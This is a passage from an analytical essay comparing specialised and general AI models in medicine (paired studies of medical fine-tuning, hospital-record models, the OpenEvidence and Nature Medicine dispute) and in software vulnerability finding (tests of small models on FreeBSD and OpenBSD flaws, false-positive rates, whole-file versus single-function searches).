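Some researchers outside security make a similar case about AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most requests an agent sends are fairly simple, and that developers send them all to one large general model largely out of habit. It outlines a way to move existing agents to small models.

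The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default because coordinating tools and moving data often limit an agent's performance. It reserves large models for the hardest cases, including complex multi-step reasoning and safety-critical judgement. Finding the OpenBSD flaw seems to fall under that exception. These papers therefore support Fort more on routine work than on the hardest detection.

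More reasoning doesn't reliably make general models better at security work. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Cisco Talos, a security research group, tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on whether they could tell real log records from synthetic ones, using about 80,000 records. Higher reasoning settings often cost more without improving the result, and sometimes gave worse scores. Bianco also measured how far each combination's worst result fell below its typical one, since an occasional bad run can make a security team miss an intrusion. Talos tested no specialised models, so the results support matching the model to the task but don't show that security training helps.

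Private data gives specialised models a more direct advantage. Anderson argues in *Swiss Army LLMs Won't Protect You. Purpose-Built Cybersecurity AI Will* that a model trained on one organisation's logs can learn what normal activity looks like there and detect an intruder who behaves slightly differently. Smaller models also respond faster and cost less per request, which matters when software has to check a constant stream of events. Anderson writes for Splunk, a security vendor owned by Cisco, and his main example of a specialised model comes from Cisco. He also puts the accuracy of general models at about 80% without citing a test.

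Many organisations can't send their code or logs to an outside company. AISLE's Snapshot runs inside the customer's own data centre, even one with no internet connection, according to Help Net Security's *AISLE Snapshot keeps source code under enterprise control during vulnerability scanning* (2026). AISLE claims that Snapshot is about ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos and has a false positive rate under 5%. The rate presumably means that fewer than 5% of its reports are wrong, since wrongly flagging 5% of sound functions could produce 5,000 false alarms in a codebase with 100,000 of them. The announcement describes no test behind either claim.

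A defender who runs the model locally also depends less on its developer. Vlcek points out that a provider can retire a model, raise its price, tighten its rules or lose permission to offer it, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 also required it to keep prompts and outputs for safety monitoring, and a security team's could include unpublished flaws and details of its own defences. No provider can switch off an open-weight model running on the defender's own machines, and no outside filter blocks the defender's security requests.

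Attackers can use open-weight models as freely as defenders can. AISLE's Jaya Baloo accepts this in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, but she argues that restricting access widens the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

Specialised systems that an organisation controls locally can be well worth having even if they don't match the best general models. If a hospital or a ministry can't use an outside service, the realistic alternative to a local AI tool is an older scanner or no scanner. The local tool can still miss flaws that an attacker with a frontier model would find.

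### What happens when the underlying model improves

The main reply to Fort is that a system built around someone else's models improves when those models do, so its success would depend on progress in general models even if the company that built it never trained a frontier model.

AISLE's own statements support this reply. AISLE argues that its system did well with small models, then invites readers to imagine how capable the system is now that it can use open-weight models with about 3 trillion parameters. Vlcek writes that changing the model can change a security system's behaviour "at the deepest level". Even the cheap models come from general AI development. OpenAI, a frontier developer, made five of the six that Fort compared in nano-analyzer.

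Cohere, a Canadian developer of general models, completed its purchase of AISLE in November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Fort's new job at Cohere includes connecting security research with the training of the company's base models, according to Lupa.cz's *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*. That suggests he expects to gain something from changing the model too. The sale itself is weaker evidence, because Cohere had other reasons to want AISLE. In BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang says that defenders often have to expose sensitive data to a provider to secure their systems, and that Cohere wants to offer them an alternative.

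To separate the model's contribution to progress from the system's, a tester can change one and keep the other fixed. Fort tested nano-analyzer with different models. Across four small tests, it was right in all 12 runs with GPT-5.4, in 8 of 12 with the much cheaper GPT-5.4-nano, and in 12 of 13 with GPT-OSS-120B, at roughly a sixtieth of GPT-5.4's price. The better model helped within the GPT-5.4 family, but GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap model from outside that family, came very close to GPT-5.4.

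The instructor in *System Over Model, Tested* changed the system without changing either model. The extra stage that had shortened Gemma's list also cut GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 reports to 4. Defenders could keep making improvements like this during a pause, although this one removed false alarms and didn't find any additional flaws. Better context can also help a model detect more flaws, as Fort's hints may have done with the OpenBSD flaw. Neither experiment shows how long such gains would continue with the same model.

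## Medical language models and clinical products against general models

Testers can also measure the effect of medical training by giving the same questions to a medical model and the base model it was built from. Any consistent difference in their scores should come from the medical training, since the rest of the system stays the same.

Many comparisons of medical and general models don't isolate the effect of medical training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, for example, compared the two kinds of model on questions about HIV care. Apart from Google's MedGemma-27B, which often came second, the medical models did no better than several of the general ones. The paper warns that this doesn't show medical training to be ineffective, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. A medical model built on a weak base model can lose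 to a newer general model even if the medical training helped it a lot.

Doctors choosing a tool instead want to know whether the clinical products on sale beat the best general models. The evidence on that is newer, and the companies involved dispute much of it.

### Medical training with the base model held fixed

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared each of ten medical language models with the base model it was adapted from. The base models were open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Where the developers disclosed their medical training data, it was mostly public: journal articles from the PubMed database, clinical guidelines and exam questions.

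A model's score can change a lot with the layout of the prompt, and a layout chosen to suit the medical model is rarely the best for its base model. Jeong's team therefore chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried up to 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples, for a maximum of 110 combinations, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of practice questions.

They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, allowing repeats, and for each sample subtracted the base model's accuracy from the medical model's. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of these differences were all above zero, a loss if they were all below zero, and a tie otherwise. By their account, none of the papers that introduced these medical models had tested for statistical significance.

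Jeong's 2024 study tested text models only on medical knowledge. The 2025 version added questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient's record shows diabetes or what an abbreviation in it means. The figures below come from the 2025 version.

| Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | Tie | Base model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | none | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
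| Medical knowledge | three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | none | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The last row looks the worst for medical training, with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses. But it covers only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), because the notes in the other datasets were too long to fit alongside examples.

Some of the losses also have little to do with medicine. One model, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, which counted as wrong. When the team forced every model to pick an answer letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and 68.5% of the comparisons were ties. I think the table is better evidence that this kind of training usually made little difference than that it did harm.

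Two medical models did much better on clinical notes than their shared base, Llama-2-70B. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat the base on 87.5% of the datasets and Med42-v1-70B beat it on 75%, and neither lost to it on any. But the base had not been trained to follow instructions, while both medical models were trained partly on conversational text, so some of their gain may come from learning to answer questions at all. When the prompt included three examples showing the base what to do, Clinical-Camel no longer beat it on any dataset, although Med42-v1 still did on two of three.

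Jeong's team also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical versions then scored an average of 1.6 points higher on knowledge questions, but no higher on clinical notes.

A likely explanation is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material. Their developers don't publish full lists of their training data, but PubMed articles are easy to collect from the web. Training on them again would add little.

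Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) found an even less favourable pattern in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* They compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the 12 performed worse than their bases. They point out that earlier positive results came mainly from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect clinical work.

### When further training does help

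Different methods of medical training have quite different effects. *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of two of them on French medical questions. Continued pretraining continues the model's original kind of training, here on 4 gigabytes of text from French medical websites. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on questions paired with good answers, here about 540,000 of them. The researchers applied each method alone, and both in sequence, to 12 starting models with 4 billion to 13 billion parameters.

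Continued pretraining alone did not significantly improve multiple-choice results for 8 of the 12 models, while fine-tuning alone improved results for 11 of the 12. The general version of Mistral-7B answered 28.5% of single-answer questions correctly before either, 27.2% after continued pretraining and 32.9% after fine-tuning. Doing both gave 32.3% and cost over $1,500 for a model of that size, compared with $360 for fine-tuning alone.

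These gains are real but narrow. The fine-tuning and test questions came from the same collection, so the models may have learned its style as well as some medicine. Fine-tuning also often made answers to open questions worse. Instruction-tuned Gemma-4B's score fell from 47.7 to 20.2 on a 100-point scale, with MedGemma-27B as the judge. Starting from a model that already had medical pretraining gave no consistent advantage.

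All the models in these paired studies are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic trained a frontier model further on medicine. They are better evidence about what a hospital or a small company can expect from training an open-weight model further on public medical text.

### Hospital records

Hospitals have patient records that general developers cannot collect from the web. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used records from NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, to build a family of models called Lang1. They pretrained the models from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of clinical notes mixed with 627 billion tokens from the web. The largest model has only 7 billion parameters.

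Jiang's team tested the models on five predictions that affect how a hospital runs:

- whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days
- whether a patient will die within 30 days
- how long a patient will stay
- how serious the patient's other illnesses are, for coding purposes
- whether an insurer will refuse to pay

They scored the models by AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

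Without fine-tuning on the five tasks, both general and specialised models did poorly on all of them except predicting deaths. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by roughly 4 to 7 points. It also beat general models up to 671 times its size that had not been fine-tuned, by roughly 2 to 24 points.

The smaller gap better measures what pretraining on hospital records adds, because both the specialised and the general models had learned from the hospital's past cases. Part of the larger gap comes from fine-tuning, and a hospital could also fine-tune an open-weight general model. The fine-tuned general models had at most about 70 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how well a frontier model would do with the same cases to learn from.

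There are good reasons to expect specialised models to do well here even if general models keep improving. Hospital notes are full of local abbreviations, copied passages and half-finished sentences, and privacy law keeps nearly all of them off the web. More importantly, the text often doesn't contain the answer. For example, whether an insurer refuses a claim depends on that insurer's rules and on how the hospital usually writes up its claims. Even a brilliant doctor who had never worked there would struggle to predict the insurer's decision. A weaker model trained on thousands of past claims and their outcomes has information that better reasoning can't replace.

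The small single-task models in finance had a similar advantage. Lang1's result depends on local records, which also limits how far it extends. Diagnosing a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms depends much more on knowledge from textbooks and journals, and Lang1's tasks don't measure that.

### Medical images

The two available comparisons on medical images gave different results. Jeong's team also tested two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, against their base models on eight sets of questions about scans, tissue slides and similar pictures. Neither consistently outperformed its base model, even after fine-tuning.

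*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* gives a more positive account of MedGemma, which Google built from its general model Gemma 3. MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, though larger general models often did better overall. The most compute-intensive model in the comparison required about 500 times as much computation as the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. MedGemma also lost very little of Gemma 3's general ability.

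One possible reason for the difference is that LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo learned from pictures in journal articles and textbooks, which general models may also have seen. Another is that Google evaluated its own model, MedGemma. The advantage also seems specific to images. In Belmadani's French tests, MedGemma-4B got 26.4% of single-answer text questions right before any further training, compared with 27.1% for plain Gemma.

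A 500-fold saving matters a lot to a clinic that wants to check every X-ray, even if a frontier model would read some of them better. General models have improved since they were compared with MedGemma, and many now accept images, so MedGemma's lead may have shrunk.

### General models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate

Many doctors use OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, products that use a language model to answer clinical questions from medical literature or edited reference articles, while few use research models like Meditron or Lang1. Both products are closed, and outsiders don't know which base models they use or how much medical training those models had. Comparing either one with a general model therefore tests the whole product.

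Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (December 2025) reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better than the two products. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a new test rated by clinicians. The reviewers' reports and the team's replies are public in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

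The published study had three stages. The first used 500 randomly selected questions from MedQA, the exam benchmark on which GPT-4 with Medprompt had outscored Med-PaLM 2. A program checked each response against the answer key.

The second stage used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. OpenAI built HealthBench, and its own model, GPT-5.2, scored highest. The three competing general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as the judges, deciding by majority vote whether each answer met the criteria. The general models beat both clinical products in both of these stages.

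For the third stage, the team took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during ordinary work. They also added a sixth system, the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, which makes 1,800 sets of ratings. The average scores were:

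| System | Average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The differences within the top three and within the bottom three were not statistically significant. A free search summary did about as well as the clinical products.

All 12 clinicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical products, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, although their ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other about nine times in ten. The overall ranking is fairly reliable for these 100 questions, but it comes from averaging many noisy judgements.

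The systems did not differ significantly in how much harmful content or how many invented facts they produced. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was 2.84, for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so poor clarity explains a good part of its lower overall score.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the three general models refused 1% to 3%. Its score depends heavily on how the clinicians rated those refusals. If they gave the refusals an average of 2, UpToDate's actual answers averaged about 3.44, not far behind Claude. A refusal doesn't help a doctor, so it is reasonable to count it against the product. But refusing is a different problem from giving bad advice, and the company could fix it without a better model.

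### The dispute over the study

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for the journal to retract the study and apologise publicly. Its co-founder, Daniel Nadler, objected in particular to the use of MedQA and HealthBench, because general models may have seen the questions during training. UpToDate said the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The study team had released its rating instructions and sample questions from the third stage, but not the full set of questions.

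OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says members of the team had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, told Spichak that the team stands by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require, but declined to comment further. Oermann is also an author of the Lang1 paper, which argues that general models are not good enough for hospital operations, so his published work doesn't consistently favour general models.

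The journal's reviewers had raised the technical problems before publication. One reviewer's main objection was that the evaluation was circular, because in the first draft an OpenAI model was the only judge on an OpenAI benchmark and another OpenAI model came top. The reviewer also objected that the general models might have trained on the public questions, and that the team had used the general models through APIs but typed questions to the clinical products into web pages. Hidden instructions, length limits and formatting can differ between APIs and web pages.

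Vishwanath's team responded by replacing the single judge with the panel of three and adding the clinicians' ratings. They said they had to use web pages because the clinical products had no public API. The reviewer accepted the panel as an improvement, but wrote that some circularity remained and that the clinicians' ratings should be the primary evidence.

I think Nadler's objection considerably weakens the first two stages but doesn't explain the third, which still favoured the general models. The hospital's 100 questions in that stage were unpublished, so no model could have memorised the answers, and neither OpenAI nor any AI judge took part in the scoring.

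The other objections do apply to the third stage. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general model, which may have favoured general models. Copying answers from a web page can also damage their formatting, and OpenEvidence lost most on clarity. The reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers, which would have helped separate differences in medical knowledge from differences in writing style.

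The timing of the tests may also have favoured the general models. The team used OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, and UpToDate in November 2025 and February 2026. The general models' answers date from February 2026. If some of the products' scores come from the earlier sessions, the general models had up to five extra months of progress.

Another reviewer speculated that general models may be ahead because their developers release new versions more often, and that the advantage of medical training might become visible if general models' progress slows. A pause would create such a slowdown.

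### The opposite result from OpenEvidence's users

Within weeks, a second group, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence was better than the general models. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026 and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on.

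Physicians saw two answers to a question from their own specialty, in identical formatting and without names, and said which was better. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. Feng's team scored each system by its win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Scores run from −100%, if physicians always prefer the other answer, to 100%, if they always prefer the system's. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily a doctor could check the answer. Its biggest lead was on sources, at 38.8%.

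OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study, emailed the physicians and ran the survey. Spichak reports that it also paid the physicians. It began sending the emails on 16 June, four days after *Nature Medicine* published the critical study. The researchers were not affiliated with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These steps make the analysis easier to trust than the choice of questions and physicians.

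OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 (about 1.2%) completed the survey. Roughly half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, though by a smaller margin, so familiarity explains only part of the preference.

The questions may have helped OpenEvidence, just as NYU Langone's may have helped the general models. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes difficult cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, each study mostly tested the tool it favoured on the kind of question doctors already take to that tool, and both results could be correct.

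Feng's team could partly check this because they also included 187 questions from HealthBench. On these, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell from 24.7% to 14.1%, but OpenEvidence still came first. The source of the questions could therefore explain some of its lead, though probably not all. The same recruited physicians judged both sets, so this check doesn't address bias in who answered the survey.

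Answer length probably explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over those two.

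OpenEvidence may also have improved. Vishwanath's team last used it in February 2026, and Feng's team used the version available on 15 June. Feng's team used its programming interface to avoid the formatting problems that come from copying text off a web page. Clarity had been OpenEvidence's main weakness in the earlier study.

Feng's team also asked the three general models to make the same comparisons as the physicians. The models mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but their rankings of the others were unreliable, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Even their combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians'. These results are a reason to put less weight on the HealthBench stage of the *Nature Medicine* study, where similar models voted.

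### Harder tests than exams

Scores on MedQA have moved even closer to the maximum since 2024. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence says that its newer model answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. That is a difference of two to six questions. The company also claims to lead on three harder benchmarks, including a version of HealthBench. OpenEvidence had previously attacked a study for using MedQA and HealthBench, so it is a little odd that it now advertises these results, though it adds that such tests leave out the doctor who would use the answer.

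*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an exam can miss. Ten systems, two of them medical, answered three kinds of question in Chinese. The first kind was multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines, and every system got at least 311 of 319 right. The second kind described a case, stated the clinical question and gave all the facts needed to answer it. The third was a complete laboratory report from a real patient, with no indication of what the problem was.

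Physicians wrote a list of points that a good answer should contain. A system's score was the share of those points it earned, and any answer with a serious safety error scored zero. Scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 on the described cases and from 0.18 to 0.45 on the laboratory reports. The systems usually identified the abnormal results, but they seldom named the relevant guideline or recommended the next steps that the physicians wanted.

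The two medical systems came first and second overall. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, scored 0.563 and OpenEvidence scored 0.449, almost the same as the general model Kimi-K3 at 0.446. OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports, with 0.447 against 0.345 for Kimi-K3, but seventh on the described cases.

This is some support for medical systems from a group with no obvious link to OpenEvidence. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant, and they asked each question only once. To earn many of the points, answers also had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt hadn't asked for one. That rule favours systems built to cite their sources or trained on Chinese medicine. Doctors may well want citations, but a general model could often supply them if asked. Zhao and colleagues also didn't add retrieval to the general models,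 so the test doesn't show how much of the lead a simple search tool would remove.

They conclude that two medical systems are too few to say anything about medical systems as a class. I think the product comparisons as a whole don't support a conclusion about the class either, because the rankings change with the questions, the judges and the month, and no comparison yet separates the effect of medical training from the effects of retrieval and presentation.

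### Trials on patients

None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

A trial could settle much of the argument by randomly assigning doctors to a clinical product, a current general model with access to the same medical sources, or neither. The trial needs the group with neither because both tools might be useless or harmful in practice.

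Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose it measures a bad outcome such as an emergency readmission. Let p be the average rate of that outcome and δ the difference between two groups that the trial should be able to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of patients have the bad outcome with one tool and 9% with the other, p is 0.095 and δ is 0.01, so each group needs about 13,800 patients. Assigning whole clinics or doctors to a tool requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results.

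The trial would also need to keep the models on both sides current. In *GastroGPT*, a specialised model for stomach and bowel disease scored 8.1 out of 10 on simulated cases, ahead of Claude at 7.0, Google's Bard at 5.7 and GPT-4 at 5.2. Google retired the name Bard in early 2024, so the result is almost no guide to today's general models. A year-long trial that fixed its versions at the start would also be testing outdated models by the time its results came out. It would be better to assign doctors to the latest version of each tool and let both sides update, which is also how hospitals use them.

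Rodman doubts that anyone expects a reference tool to change patient outcomes by itself. If he is right, even 13,800 patients per group might be too few to detect a difference between two fairly good tools. Prescribing errors and missed diagnoses would be more practical to count, since they follow more directly from the decisions the tools are supposed to improve.

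## Finding software flaws with and without being shown where to look

A tester can often check a reported software flaw by running the program, so models should be easier to compare in software security than in medicine. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026, and few outsiders could compare it directly with other models. Researchers and security companies instead tested whether other models could also find flaws that Anthropic had described.

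The results depend heavily on how much code each model had to search. A function is a named block of code that does one job, often in a few dozen lines. A file can hold dozens of functions, and an operating system can have tens of thousands of files. Anthropic searched whole projects but asked each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a single file.

### One function and a hint

Fort published AISLE's tests within two days of Anthropic's announcement. He gave eight models only the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, told them that it handles credentials arriving over the network, and asked them to assess its security. Each model got one request, with no tools and no way to run the code. The flaw is a buffer overflow, in which the program copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. All eight models found it, including GPT-OSS-20B, which uses only 3.6 billion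 of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The models' results differed much more on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Fort graded their explanations from A+ to F, and only GPT-OSS-120B recovered the full reasoning. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, got an A− for recovering part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, but it described the OpenBSD code as robust and got an F.

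Most of the eight were small general models, but DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Mistral built Codestral for programming. None was a security model, so the tests provide evidence about size and price but not about security training.

Fort also tested whether models could recognise safe code. He used a short program that appears to let a user tamper with a database query but actually discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified the program as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-4.1 did not. Fort describes the results from more than 25 models as close to inverse scaling, with small models beating large ones. That seems too strong. GPT-OSS-120B did worse than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.6 also got it right. The program also comes from a public benchmark that was almost certainly in the models'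 training data.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions from these tests than the results support. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes with smaller, cheaper public models. In an exchange with Fort under the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the essayist objected that Fort had shown this only when the models were given snippets of code and hints.

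Fort had already written that his results were an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also argues that a well-designed system would itself narrow the search to snippets like these. If he is right, showing a model one function is a reasonable test of one stage of the work. But the system would also show the model thousands of functions with no flaws, and the original tests barely measured how models perform on those.

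### False alarms on repaired code

Soon after Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in the original code in all 18 runs, but they also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18. GPT-OSS-120B never reported a flaw in the repaired code, Qwen3 32B did once and Codestral did twice. GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 did all three times.

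Suppose a scanner with that false positive rate checks 1,000 functions, of which one has a flaw. Let b be the share of functions with a flaw, s the share of flawed functions that the model catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of its reports that are real is:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With b = 0.001, s = 1 and f = 12/18, this comes to 0.15%. Out of 1,000 functions, the model flags the one flawed function and about 666 of the 999 sound ones, so someone has to read about 667 reports to find one real flaw.

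A real scan would probably produce a lower rate of false alarms, because the repaired function still copies data that an attacker controls and so looks much more dangerous than most code. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B might have a far lower rate than the others, but three correct answers are too few to establish that. A model that wrongly flagged the repaired code 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting three in a row right.

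For half of the reports to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To be reasonably confident that a model's rate was that low, a tester would have to run it on roughly 3,000 functions without flaws and get no false alarms. Testing it on one repaired function can give a useful warning but a poor estimate of the rate.

*System Over Model, Tested* gives a better idea of what happens on ordinary code. Before any review, Gemma 4 31B flagged 157 possible flaws in about 50 FreeBSD files, about one per 130 lines, and GPT-OSS-20B flagged 173. The scanner's own review removed most of these, but what remained was still mostly noise.

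The wording of the request probably causes some of the false alarms. Fort accepts that his prompt may have pushed the models towards reporting something. In the instructor's tests, which gave no hints, four of five local set-ups, including one with GPT-OSS-20B, told the flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and tested Mythos Preview on its own code, likewise says that models asked to find bugs in code will report some even when it has none. In its experience, vague findings vastly outnumber solid ones. It found Mythos Preview clearly better in this respect, partly because the model could combine several weaknesses into a working demonstration that a reviewer can check.

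Anthropic largely avoided false positives by using an automatic check for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and encountered no false positives. The six models Fort tested could only read the code, so some of the apparent difference between them and Mythos Preview comes from the check, which a cheap model could also use.

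### The same flaws in whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test of five models without the hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave the models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the relevant function. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest public models at the time, and the open-source DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

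The table gives the number of runs, out of eight, in which a model's main finding was in the right function. For OpenBSD, a run counted only if the model also named at least two of the flaw's three elements and did not conclude that the code was safe.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
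| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given whole files and in 61 of 80 when given only the function. The strongest public models did about as badly as the open ones on whole files, so the difficulty of searching a file wasn't limited to small or cheap models.

The models did better in Semgrep's tables than in its summary or some later accounts. Semgrep writes in the summary that none of the models found the two flaws without very revealing hints, and the later accounts add that the models mostly failed even on single functions. But Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once when given only the function. Semgrep also writes that DeepSeek R1 had five misses and three empty responses on the FreeBSD function, but those are its results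 for the whole file. In the table for the single function, it has three correct findings.

No model got full marks on the FreeBSD function, but full marks required the exact size of the overflow or a limit that the project defines in another file. A defender could fix the flaw without knowing either. Some of the partial marks may be generous, because Semgrep awarded them for noticing a problem with how the code rounds lengths. In the instructor's first scan, Gemma noticed that problem but missed the overflow.

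The OpenBSD results also help explain why Semgrep and Fort reached such different conclusions. Models that saw only the function usually noticed the missing check and the eventual crash, but in 36 of 40 runs they left out the third element, which seems to be the wraparound of large numbers. Fort gave his models a hint to think about wraparound, but only one of the eight gave the full explanation, so the hint helped with the hardest part but didn't provide the full answer.

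The whole-file failures in the table are also less complete than they look. In seven of eight runs, Opus 4.6 mentioned the FreeBSD function, but only after a wrong first finding. Someone who read one of those reports to the end would have had a good chance of catching the flaw.

Semgrep's eight runs are also few compared with Anthropic's thousand or so on OpenBSD. A model with a 31% chance of finding a flaw on each run would miss it in all eight about 5% of the time. Nobody has published how often Mythos Preview finds the OpenBSD flaw in eight attempts at the right file, so Semgrep's test can't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

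Two later tests also gave models the file containing the flaw but no other information about it. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) used six tasks based on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Each of three models could search and read the source code and had three attempts per task. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw and nearly explained the OpenBSD one when shown snippets in Fort's tests, but those results did not predict how it would do when searching files.

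The models usually failed because they settled too early on another plausible problem in the same file. This suggests that a system could help by making the model keep looking after its first idea. GPT-5.5's five successes came from only two of the six tasks, so its lead over Opus 4.7 could easily change with a different set of flaws.

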